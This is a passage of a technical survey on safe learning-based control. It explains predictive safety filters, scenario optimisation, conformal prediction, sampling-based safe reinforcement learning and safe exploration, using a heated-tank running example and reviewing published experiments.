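| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With five steps, the baseline didn't plan far enough ahead to detect the danger. With 15, it often failed to find a solution and had no fallback. The return plan eliminated both kinds of failure, and with the longest performance plan it raised the cost by only 7%.

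The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than the zero failure counts suggest. Each count comes from 48 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The experimenters used a constant $\beta$ of 2, which the proof doesn't cover. They also designed the backup controller from a linearised version of the true dynamics, which a real agent would not have.

### Filters that use a return plan

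*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses the return plan to filter actions proposed by any source, such as a learning algorithm or a human driver. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that ends in the safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed action can start such a plan, the filter passes it unchanged.

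A barrier function needs an explicit formula for the region where the system may operate. Here the region consists of all states from which the filter can find a plan, so nobody has to compute it in advance. This helps in systems with many state coordinates, because that computation can grow exponentially with their number. But the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

The filter doesn't compute enclosing sets. It plans a single trajectory with the model's best estimate and tightens the constraints along the way, so that the true trajectory can deviate from the plan without breaking them. At step $i$ of the plan, the constraints shrink by the fraction

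$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}} .$$

The designer chooses $\epsilon$. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a feedback controller could bring the system back to the planned trajectory after a disturbance, and values near 0 mean fast correction. The proof requires such a controller to exist, but the filter doesn't have to compute it. The plan must also stay where the model is accurate enough, so the filter can use a smaller error bound than one covering the entire state space.

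If the filter can't find a plan of full length, it searches again with one step fewer, then two fewer, until the system reaches the safe set. The old plan, with small corrections, solves these shorter problems. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the first search succeeds, the system meets its constraints at all times with the chosen probability. The theorem requires the error bounds to be small enough and to change slowly enough between neighbouring states. Because these limits are hard to calculate, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest starting with cautious values and checking them against models drawn at random from the posterior. The theorem therefore shows that safe settings can exist under its assumptions, but it doesn't certify the ones a particular user picks.

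In their simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum from hanging straight down (0°) to upright (180°) without going past 190°. Without the filter, it learned to do this but went well past the limit along the way. With a filter based on ten data points, the pendulum moved cautiously and stayed within its limits. After the experimenters updated the filter's model with about 18,000 data points from those runs, the algorithm completed the swing. The learning problem was fairly easy because the model already contained the right terms for the pendulum's equation and had only to estimate their coefficients.

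Koller and colleagues object to choosing the safe action closest to the proposal, because a close action is not necessarily a good one. In their example, an agent stands at 0 on a number line and may move one place left, one place right, or stay. The best position is −1, which is forbidden, and the second best is +1. The agent proposes to move left, and the closest safe action is to stay. It proposes the same move at every step, so it remains at 0 forever, although it could have moved to +1. Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce this problem in their simulation by penalizing the learning algorithm whenever the filter changes its proposal, which discourages such proposals.

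### Learning the backup policy in advance

The planning filters above assume a known backup controller and deterministic dynamics. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, learn the backup policy and allow random noise in the system. They write every plausible model as

$$f(x,a) = \mu(x,a) + \beta\,\sigma(x,a)\,\eta(x,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1,$$

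with one such equation for each state coordinate. Choosing the function $\eta$ amounts to choosing which of the plausible models is true. This turns the search for a backup policy into a game between two players, which a computer can play entirely in simulation. One player picks actions to keep a safety cost low, and the other picks $\eta$ to make it high. The result is a policy $\pi_s$ and a function $V(x)$ that gives the expected total safety cost from state $x$ if the system follows $\pi_s$ under the worst plausible model.

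Because $V$ already summarises the future, the filter needs to look only one step ahead. It picks the action closest to the proposal for which

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1})\right] \le \xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a threshold that the designer sets. If noise carries the system to a state where $V$ is above $\xi$, the backup policy takes over until $V$ has fallen again. This makes the calculation at each step much cheaper than planning a whole sequence of actions.

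Because of the noise, the guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps $K$. Curi and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation within $K$ steps is at most

$$\delta_w + \delta_f - \delta_w \delta_f ,$$

where $\delta_f$ is the chance that the true dynamics are not among the plausible models and $\delta_w$ is the remaining risk from noise. The proof requires the backup policy to reduce $V$ on average from every safe state, even under the worst plausible model. It also assumes that the learning algorithm has found the best backup policy and the correct $V$. Standard reinforcement learning methods only approximate both, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to the policy a user actually gets.

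Curi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated systems, using an ensemble of five neural networks as the model. In the first, an aircraft's pitch angle started at −0.2 radians and had to stay at or below zero. The filter was the only one of four methods with no violations, and it performed comparably to the others. In the second, a running robot had to keep its average speed below 2. The filter and a rival model-based method both avoided violations, and the filter earned more reward. Curi and colleagues attribute the difference to the backup policy, since the robot slows down if it does nothing, but the aircraft needs active control to stay safe. The first ten episodes used unfiltered random actions, which happened to be safe from the starting positions in these two systems.

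### Estimating a policy's risk before running it

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, check a whole policy before the system runs it. They build on PILCO, a method that learns policies from little data by simulating them in a Gaussian process model. To predict several steps ahead, they use moment matching, which calculates the mean and variance of the true distribution at each step and continues with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. With $S$ for the set of safe states, they estimate the probability that the entire run is safe as

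$$Q \approx \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\left[x_t \in S\right].$$

If $Q$ is above a threshold, the system runs the policy and the model learns from the new data. Otherwise, the algorithm gives safety more weight relative to reward and searches for another policy. When a policy's $Q$ is well above the threshold, the algorithm lowers the weight again.

This is an estimate without a proof, because each approximation can be wrong by an unknown amount. The product treats safety at different steps as independent. For a tank with a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, it always gives a 37% chance of a safe run, although the true chance can be anything from zero to 99%. Moment matching treats the model's error at each step as unrelated to earlier errors, so it can make the predicted spread too small when the same error repeats.

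The estimates were still useful in simulation. In one task, a car had to cross a junction without hitting a second car, with a permitted risk of 10% per run. The algorithm caused 30 collisions in 526 runs, or 5.7%. A version with a fixed penalty for danger and no check caused 614, 32 or 81 collisions in 720 runs, depending on the size of the penalty. The best fixed penalty was slightly safer than the algorithm, at 4.4%, but the user would have had to find it by trial and error. In one of 48 repetitions, the algorithm never found a policy whose estimated risk was low enough, so the car never moved.

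In a heating task, the algorithm had to warm one room from 15 °C to 20 °C without letting an adjacent room on the same air supply go above 20.5 °C. Plain PILCO broke the limit in 4.5 of 5 episodes on average. The algorithm with the check never did, and its temperature error was practically the same. With a simulated swimming robot, an average of one episode in ten broke a constraint, exactly the permitted rate. These results suggest that the estimate is good enough for a tolerance of 10%, but they are little evidence that it is good enough for 0.01%.

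### The cost of looking further ahead

Enclosing sets have the opposite problem. They never leave out a plausible state, but they grow with each step and can become too large for any plan to pass. For a system with one state coordinate and a linear prior model, the half-width of Koller and colleagues' set follows

$$r_{t+1} = \left(|A| + L_e\right) r_t + \beta\sigma .$$

Suppose heat loss shrinks any difference in the tank's temperature by 5% per step, so $A = 0.95$. Suppose also that $L_e = 0.2$ and $\beta\sigma$ is 1 °C at every step. The half-width is 1 °C after one step, 6.7 °C after five and 20 °C after ten. A plan to hold the tank at 70 °C would pass a check against an 80 °C limit over five steps but fail over ten, although the model is equally accurate at every step.

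One reply is to include feedback in the plan. A fixed list of actions ignores the fact that the controller will see the actual temperature and can correct for it. Koller and colleagues therefore let each planned action depend on the state,

$$a_t = k_t + K(x_t - c_t),$$

where $k_t$ is the planned setting and $K$ is the strength of the correction. Suppose the controller lowers the heater by one unit for each degree above the plan, and each unit is worth 0.4 °C per step. Then $A$ falls to 0.55. The $L_e$ term rises to 0.28, because the action now varies as well as the state, but the total factor is 0.83 instead of 1.15. The half-width is now 3.6 °C after five steps and 5.0 °C after ten, and it never exceeds 6 °C.

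The planner must also check that the heater has room to make these corrections. If the temperature may be 5 °C off, the planned setting must be at least five units from either end of the heater's range. Koller and colleagues fix $K$ in advance because optimising it along with the plan seemed too slow and numerically unstable.

Another approach is to plan fewer steps. Koller and colleagues compared return plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the agent gathered data about it. With one step, the agent could hardly leave the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps gave the most information. With five, the set of possible final states was so large that the agent became too cautious, especially early on, when it knew little. After 50 steps of continuous operation, three-step and four-step plans had done about equally well, but after 200 the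 four-step plans had done clearly better. The best length therefore depends on how much the agent knows, and Koller and colleagues suggest adjusting it during operation.

A plan must be long enough to reach a state that counts as safe. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² takes about three seconds to stop, or about 31 steps of a tenth of a second. If only a stationary car counts as safe, the plan must cover the whole stop. Plans can be shorter if the safe set is larger. For example, it could include every speed and distance from which full braking is known to be enough to stop the car in time. But someone has to establish that set beforehand, which requires knowledge of the brakes.

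Tightening the constraints has a similar drawback. Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum simulation used $\rho = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a 50-step plan. With these values, their formula shrinks the constraints by 50% at step 25 and by 99% at step 50. The safe set allowed angles up to 30° from hanging straight down, but the plan had to end within 0.4°. A slightly larger $\epsilon$ would have left no permitted final state.

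Better approximations can also slow the growth. In a second version of their method, Koller and colleagues linearise the learned mean as well as the prior model. This replaces $L_e$, a property of the unknown dynamics that the user has to assume, with slopes computed from the fitted model. They expect this to give smaller sets in many applications.

Some of the excess size remains because the sets don't record which dynamics led to which state. The calculation therefore allows the heater to be as strong as possible at one step and as weak as possible at another, even at the same temperature and setting, although no single tank could behave that way. Planning against complete models sampled from the posterior avoids this contradiction, but a sample covers only some of the plausible dynamics.

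## How many simulated trials does a certificate need?

A planner can draw complete models from the learned distribution, run the plan in each and count the runs that break a constraint, instead of enclosing every plausible trajectory. The count measures the risk of a whole run directly, without a union bound over steps.

The simplest rule accepts a plan if $N$ independent runs show no violation. If each run has a probability $p$ of breaking a constraint, all $N$ runs pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a plan whose risk $p$ is at least $\varepsilon$, this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep the chance of passing such a plan below $\delta$, the user needs

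$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ the right-hand side is 458.2, so 459 clean runs show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 1%. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% raises the requirement to only 1,375 runs, but lowering the risk bound to 0.01% at 99% confidence raises it to 46,050. *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) describes the same pattern for a more general method, with the number of samples growing in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ but only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

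The result applies only to the simulator's distribution of models. If the kernel's length-scale is too long, every simulated tank responds too smoothly to its heater. A plan could then pass a million simulated runs and overheat the real tank every time. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the risk in the simulator, but they wouldn't make the simulator match the real tank any better. Trials on the real tank would avoid this problem, but if each trial had a 1% risk of spoiling a batch, 459 trials would spoil four or five batches on average.

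### Scenario optimisation

The rule above tests a plan chosen before the trials, whereas scenario optimisation uses the trials to choose the plan. Calafiore and Campi presented this method to control engineers in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). The user draws $N$ samples of whatever is uncertain, turns each into a constraint, and finds the best plan that satisfies all $N$. A sample can be a model of the tank or, as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), a sequence of disturbances over the whole planning horizon.

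Suppose the operator wants the highest heater setting that keeps all the sampled tanks below 80 °C. Each sampled tank has its own highest safe setting, and the operator chooses the lowest of these. Let $a^*$ be the setting at which a share $\varepsilon$ of all tanks in the distribution would overheat. The chosen setting can be higher than $a^*$ only if the sample contains none of the tanks that overheat at $a^*$, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So 459 samples are again enough, even though the operator picked the highest setting that passed.

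Plans with more adjustable numbers need more samples. In a convex problem with $n$ decision variables, at most $n$ of the samples determine the solution, and removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. The more samples can shape the solution, the more closely it can fit the particular sample that the user happened to draw. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the bound in a form that also lets the user discard $r$ inconvenient samples:

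$$P\left[V \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{r+n-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} .$$

Here $V$ is the probability that the solution violates the constraint for a new sample. $V$ is itself random because the solution depends on the samples, as *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) points out. With one variable and no discarded samples, the formula reduces to the rule for clean runs. At 1% risk and 99% confidence, one variable requires 459 samples, five require 1,157, and fifty require about 6,800. In the tank problem, discarding one sample lets the operator choose a higher setting but raises the requirement from 459 to 662. The version with discarded samples needs further conditions on the problem and on how the user discards samples.

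Learned dynamics are usually nonlinear, which makes the planning problem non-convex. The solution may then depend on any number of the samples, and the user can count them only after solving the problem. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note that scenario methods in this case typically give guarantees only after the problem has been solved. The guarantees also assume that the real system comes from the same distribution as the samples.

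### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use records of real runs, so it needs no simulator. For each of $m$ past runs, the operator calculates a score that measures how wrong the model was, such as the number of degrees by which the real peak temperature exceeded the predicted one. The operator then sorts the scores and uses the $k$-th smallest as a safety margin for the next run, where

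$$k = \lceil (1-\varepsilon)(m+1) \rceil .$$

With 99 past runs and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 2.1 °C, the filter allows a plan whose predicted peak is at most 77.9 °C.

The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the 95th smallest old score with probability 5%. This argument doesn't require a kernel, a norm bound or an accurate model. A poor model produces large scores and therefore a wide margin, but the guarantee still holds. The systems that Lindemann, Zhao and Yu (2024) survey in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* contain learned components too complex for most other forms of proof, so this generality makes the method attractive for them.

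Conformal prediction needs only 99 past runs for a 1% guarantee, with the largest score as the margin, compared with 459 for the rule above. It needs fewer because its guarantee is an average over the possible sets of past runs. With 99 runs, the probability that the next run exceeds the margin is 1% on average, but it is above 1% for 37% of sets. With 459 runs, it is above 1% for only 1% of sets. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the two methods are closely related, since the margin solves a scenario problem with one variable. The scores above the margin are that problem's discarded samples, which *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes as permitted exceptions.

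When an agent uses the margin to choose its actions, the new runs are usually no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose all 99 runs used settings up to 5 and the operator now uses the margin to approve setting 8. The model has no data there and its errors are probably larger, but the old scores don't reflect this. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines this problem as feedback covariate shift, in which past data influence which inputs come next but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers agents that choose their own data over many rounds.

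If the shift is known, the operator can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each old score by how much more likely its input is under the new distribution than under the old one. An agent that picks its actions at random with known probabilities can calculate some of these weights exactly. But weighting can't help with settings that the old runs never used, which are the ones an exploring agent most needs to check. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead assumes a limit on how much the score can change from one policy to the next and adds a corresponding offset to the margin. This again requires an assumption about how the system behaves where there are no data, similar to the slope limit in Fiedler and colleagues' work.

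### Testing many candidates

A test that is reliable for one plan can fail badly when a planner runs it on many. If a planner tests 1,000 unsafe plans and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. If the planner applies the most profitable of these, it applies an unsafe plan, even though the test had the promised error rate on each one. Adding some safe candidates may not help. If 100 safe plans also pass, only about 9% of the passing plans are unsafe, but if running the tank hotter earns more, those are likely to be among the most profitable, and the planner will probably choose one of them.

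When the number of candidate plans is finite, one remedy is to simulate more runs of each plan, which takes modest extra computation. To keep the chance of passing any of 1,000 unsafe plans below 1%, each one's chance of passing must be held to 0.001%, which takes 1,146 clean runs instead of 459. A million candidates take 1,833. A planner that searches a continuous range has infinitely many candidates, so this calculation no longer works and the guarantee has to rely on some other structure in the problem. In the tank problem, that structure was that a hotter setting overheats every tank that a cooler one does. Another remedy is to choose the plan first and then test it on fresh runs. If that plan fails and the planner tries its second choice, the new test needs its own share of $\delta$.

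*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing between policies. An agent that picks the most aggressive policy that still looks safe tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Conformal methods that are valid for a fixed policy also lose their guarantee when the agent uses their output to select a policy. The paper's solution is to blend a policy known to be safe with an optimised one. Apart from a rescaling, the blended policy may choose an action at most $\beta$ times as often as the safe policy does (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the model's error bounds). The agent starts with a very small $\beta$, which reproduces the safe policy, and increases it as long as a cautious estimate of the risk has stayed within the tolerance at every value so far.

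Prinster and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected loss within the tolerance with a finite amount of data, provided that the environment does not change and the calibration is stable enough. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. However, the blended policy can never take an action that has zero probability under the safe policy. The method therefore suits an agent such as a language model, whose safe policy already tries a wide range of actions, better than it suits an operator who has never turned the heater above 5.

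### Sampling whole dynamics functions

Vignola and colleagues also plan against a finite set of sampled models, but their guarantee treats the true dynamics function $f$ as fixed rather than as a random draw. They sample enough functions that at least one is probably within a small distance $\zeta$ of $f$ at every input. A policy that satisfies a slightly tightened constraint in all the samples satisfies it in the close one, even if the planner can't tell which one that is, and therefore satisfies the original constraint under $f$. Whether a sample is close to $f$ doesn't depend on the policy, so there is no selection effect, however many policies the planner searches.

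The required number of samples comes from Prajapat and colleagues, and Vignola and colleagues adapt it to functions drawn from the prior. With probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$, a function drawn from the Gaussian process prior stays within $\zeta$ of the prior mean everywhere. This defines $\phi(\zeta)$, which grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. The true function differs from the prior mean, but by assumption the difference has a norm of at most $B$, and this lowers the probability of a close draw by at most a factor of $e^{-B^2/2}$. The same holds for ordinary Gaussian numbers: a standard Gaussian variable lands within $\zeta$ of 2 at least $e^{-2}$ times as often as it lands within $\zeta$ of 0. With $d_x$ state coordinates, all the independently drawn components have to be close at once, so the probabilities multiply:

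$$P\left[\text{one sample is close}\right] \ge \exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)\right).$$

Requiring that $M$ samples all miss with probability at most $\delta$ gives

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - \exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)\right)\right)} .$$

This is the same formula as for clean runs, except that the rare event is a success instead of a failure. For $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the required number of samples is 682 with one state coordinate, about 101,000 with two and about 2.2 billion with four.

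A value of 3 for $\phi$ is optimistic, because it means that 5% of prior functions stay within $\zeta$ of the mean at every input. The tightening of the constraint shows how small $\zeta$ may have to be. If an episode has $T$ steps, each costing at most $C_{\max}$, and the process noise has standard deviation $\sigma_w$, Vignola and colleagues lower the limit on expected cost by

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\, \sqrt{d_x}\; \frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w} .$$

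One factor of $T$ appears because the two models can differ at every step, and the other because each difference can affect the cost of all later steps. Noise reduces the tightening because it makes small differences between models harder to detect. Suppose the tank runs for 100 steps with noise of 1 °C, each step above 80 °C adds 1 to the cost, and the operator is willing to lower the limit by 0.1. Then $\zeta$ must be 0.00001 °C. If the prior standard deviation is 5 °C, a random function has a 0.00016% probability of coming that close to the prior mean at one given input. For $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula therefore requires at least 21 million samples, and many more once the function has to be that close at every input.

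The number of trials needed grows at a rate that depends on the kernel. Prajapat and colleagues show that for Matérn kernels it can grow exponentially in a power of $1/\zeta$. For the squared exponential kernel it grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of $1/\zeta$.

### Using new data and choosing a policy

The algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws its $M$ functions from the prior before the first episode. After each episode, it clips them to the model's error bounds by moving any value above the upper bound or below the lower bound to that bound. If the true function is inside the bounds, clipping never moves a sample farther from it, so the close sample stays close. As the bounds narrow, the samples differ less and the constraint excludes fewer policies.

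A computer cannot store the infinitely many values of a random function, but it needs only those at the inputs a simulation visits. It draws the first value, treats it as an exact observation, and draws the next from the updated Gaussian process. The simulated tank therefore responds the same way whenever it returns to the same temperature and setting, apart from process noise.

Among the policies that pass in all $M$ samples, SBSRL chooses the one with the highest reward under the mean model. It also requires the model's total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory to exceed a threshold, so that the agent learns something from each episode. Learning stops when no safe policy meets this threshold. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is then close to the best one the agent could have reached. The agent can reach a policy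 if a continuous path of policies, all safe by some margin, connects it to a policy known to be safe at the start. It cannot reach a better policy that is separated from the starting policy by unsafe ones.

### Using far fewer samples than the proof requires

Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. They used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. With 30 samples, the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful. In the example with $B = 2$ and $\phi = 3$, the guaranteed probability of a close sample is only 18% for one coordinate and about 6 in 100 million for four, the number a cart-pole has. The true probability may be higher, but nobody has proved this.

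Thirty samples may still help, because the policy is safe as long as one sampled model is at least as dangerous for it as the real system. This is much easier to achieve than having a sample that is close to the real system at every input. If the true dynamics were exchangeable with the samples, and the policy were chosen without looking at them, the real system would be more dangerous for the policy than all 30 samples with probability 1/31, or about 3%. With five samples, the probability is 17%. This conformal argument assumes that the prior is right and that the planner did not optimise the policy against the same samples. Function sampling was meant to remove both assumptions, but using fewer samples brings them back.

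Data can also reduce the number of functions the proof requires. Prajapat and colleagues sample functions from the posterior. In a simulated pendulum task with 36 data points spread evenly over the allowed region, they calculated that 70 functions were enough for 99.9% confidence, which implies that roughly one posterior function in ten was within the tolerance of the truth. For a simulated car with 45 data points, they used up to 20 million functions. The resulting set of possible positions stayed narrow enough for a lane change over 51 steps, while Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids became extremely large within 14. In both cases they estimated $\phi$ by counting how many sampled functions stayed close to the mean, so the guarantee also depends on how accurate that estimate is. An agent just starting to explore does not have such evenly spread data.

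### Experiments with sampled models

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The constraints were on the pendulum's angular speed, with a limit of 6, and the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 1.5. Each experiment used five random seeds. SBSRL kept within the limits in every episode and reached nearly the best possible reward. A baseline that checked the constraint only in the mean model broke the limits in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

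These runs did not use the sampling method in the proof. They drew each simulated step separately from the model's distribution, so the simulated tank or pendulum could respond differently each time it returned to the same state. Like moment matching, this can understate the predicted spread. A separate comparison covered three ways of sampling, each with 30 samples:

| Sampling method | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Largest cart-pole violation, averaged over seeds |
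|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior, clipped | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| Functions redrawn from the posterior each episode, clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Each step drawn separately | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

The mean and standard deviation of the non-zero entry are consistent with the cart exceeding its limit in only one of five seeds, by about 0.13, which is too little evidence to rank the methods. The planner also enforced the constraints through fixed penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out. The experimenters judged safety from five evaluation runs per episode, which can be enough to detect frequent violations but usually not rare ones.

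The neural network version trains five networks and requires the policy to meet the constraint under each one. Vignola and colleagues present it as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. Every run started from a model trained on existing data, which could come from an unsafe policy. SBSRL stayed within the constraints in all episodes and achieved a higher reward than SOOPER, a recent safe algorithm. MBPO, a standard method that does not account for uncertainty, broke the constraints in some tasks. On the cart-pole, using more than five networks kept the system further from the limit and slightly reduced the reward.

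The last experiment used a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle made of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second. Because of delays, the model needed a window of past measurements, so it had 45 inputs. The experimenters first trained the model on 25,000 transitions recorded with a safe but mediocre policy. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its limit of 15 permitted light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes with each of three seeds, SBSRL improved on the first policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit, while a version that used only the average of the cost predictions had higher costs during training.

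The comparison with the average suggests that checking several models makes learning safer, but the experiment is too small to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 225 episodes had been independent trials of a single policy and none had a violation, they would show with 95% confidence only that its risk of a violation was below 1.3% per episode. But the policy changed after every episode, so most of the trials were of policies that the car no longer used.

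## How do certified actions improve the model?

In the check of the heated tank, setting A passed and setting B failed. The model predicted 76 °C for A and 77 °C for B, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and B's upper limit of 80.5 °C was half a degree too high. Because the settings are neighbours, a reading at A also gives information about B.

Suppose the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the model gives the responses to A and B a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance is then $c = 0.9 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.025$. After a reading $y$ at A, the Gaussian process formulas give B a new mean and variance:

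$$\mu_B' = \mu_B + \frac{c}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_w^2}\,(y - \mu_A) = 77 + 0.81\,(y - 76),$$

$$\sigma_B'^2 = \sigma_B^2 - \frac{c^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_w^2} = 2.25 - \frac{2.025^2}{2.5} = 0.61 .$$

If the thermometer shows exactly 76 °C, the prediction for B stays at 77 °C and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.78 °C. Its upper limit is then $77 + 2.33 \times 0.78 = 78.8$ °C, so B passes. Although nobody has tried B, the model's estimated chance that it would overheat the tank drops from 2.3% to 0.006%.

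However, B doesn't always pass. If the reading after applying A were 78 °C, B's standard deviation would fall just as much, but its prediction would rise to 78.6 °C. Its upper limit would then be 80.4 °C, so the filter would still reject it. Before the operator applies A, the model gives an 82% chance that the reading will be low enough for B to pass.

The operator can repeat this step with setting C, which is one notch above B and has a prediction of 78 °C and the same initial uncertainty. With a squared exponential kernel, settings two notches apart have a correlation of 0.66, so C's upper limit is 80.7 °C after the reading at A. If the operator then applies B and the reading again matches the prediction, C's upper limit falls to 79.8 °C, and C passes. Setting D has a prediction of 79 °C, and it still fails after a matching reading at C because its upper limit is 80.7 °C. D's prediction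 is only 1 °C below the tank's limit, so its standard deviation must be below 0.43 °C for it to pass. Enough repeated readings at A, B and C could achieve this, but progress slows as the tank gets closer to its limit.

### Choosing the most informative certified action

Once B has passed, the operator can apply either A or B. A second reading at A would lower B's standard deviation only from 0.78 to 0.72 °C, while a reading at B would lower it to 0.42 °C. This suggests a simple rule for gathering data: among the certified actions, choose the one whose outcome is most uncertain. In the form that Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, give it, the next experiment is

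$$a_{n+1} = \arg\max_a\; \sigma_n(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_n\left[a \text{ is unsafe}\right] \le \delta .$$

Safe active learning chooses the experiments from which a model will learn most, subject to a safety constraint. For Gaussian predictions, a larger variance means a larger entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so the rule of choosing the largest predicted variance picks the experiment whose outcome is most uncertain under the model. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) develops a version that checks the safety of each experiment at a single point.

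A real machine has to pass through other states to reach its next experiment, so the whole path must be safe, not just its end. Tebbe and colleagues consider an engine's fuel injection system, where the pressure must stay below a critical limit while a controller ramps the engine speed and rail pressure from one operating point to the next. The usual check counts violations in many simulated pressure curves, and the engine and its operators have to wait for the simulations to finish.

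Tebbe and colleagues speed up this check by estimating the middle of a distribution instead of its tail. Let $Z_t$ be the uncertain distance from the limit at time $t$ along the ramp, and $\mu_t > 0$ its mean. They define $X_t = (\mu_t - Z_t)/\mu_t$, which reaches 1 when the system reaches the limit. If $m$ is the median of the largest value of $X_t$ along the ramp and $s$ is the largest standard deviation of $X_t$, then

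$$P\left[\text{the ramp is unsafe}\right] \le 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1 - m}{s}\right).$$

For $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, the bound is 0.13%. Confirming a risk this small by counting violations takes thousands of simulated curves, but estimating a median takes far fewer. In tests, the faster check left time for more experiments.

### Which uncertainty is worth reducing?

The rule's weakness is that the most uncertain certified action may be one that nobody will ever need. If the operator has never used the tank's lowest settings, the model is very uncertain about their effects, even though they are certainly safe. An agent that looks only for uncertainty would map how the tank behaves when it is barely warm, and those readings carry little information about the hot settings that the operator wants to use.

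Choosing actions only for their reward can fail too. It worked in the tank example because the hottest certified setting was also the most informative about the next one. But suppose the prediction for B were 78.6 °C instead of 77 °C. An operator who always applied the most profitable certified setting would apply A every day. Even unlimited readings at A can't bring B's standard deviation below 0.65 °C, so B's upper limit would never fall below 80.1 °C and B would never pass. Adding readings at the setting one notch below A would help by showing how steeply the temperature rises. Unlimited readings at both settings would bring B's standard deviation down to 0.38 °C and its upper limit to 79.5 °C. But the operator would never try the lower setting, because it earns less.

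*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that deals with both problems. It considers a certified setting only if that setting could still be the best, or if a favourable result there would certify new settings. It then picks the one with the widest error band.

Suppose the tank's limit is 80 °C and its temperature rises by at most 10 °C per unit of the heater setting. The model predicts 70 to 76 °C at setting 5 and 38 to 45 °C at setting 1. The upper bound at setting 5 certifies every setting up to 5.4. If the temperature at setting 5 turned out to be 70 °C, the certified range would extend to 6. Even a temperature of 38 °C at setting 1 would certify settings only up to 5.2. The plain uncertainty rule picks setting 1 over setting 5 because its predicted range is wider. SafeOpt picks setting 5 because measuring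 it could extend the certified range, unless setting 1 could still be the most profitable.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of trials, gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. Prajapat and colleagues point out, however, that methods of this kind usually assume the agent can choose exactly where to take its next reading. That is reasonable when the agent is setting a dial, but a drone can't place itself at a chosen position and speed when getting there depends on dynamics it is still learning.

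### Enlarging a region of stability

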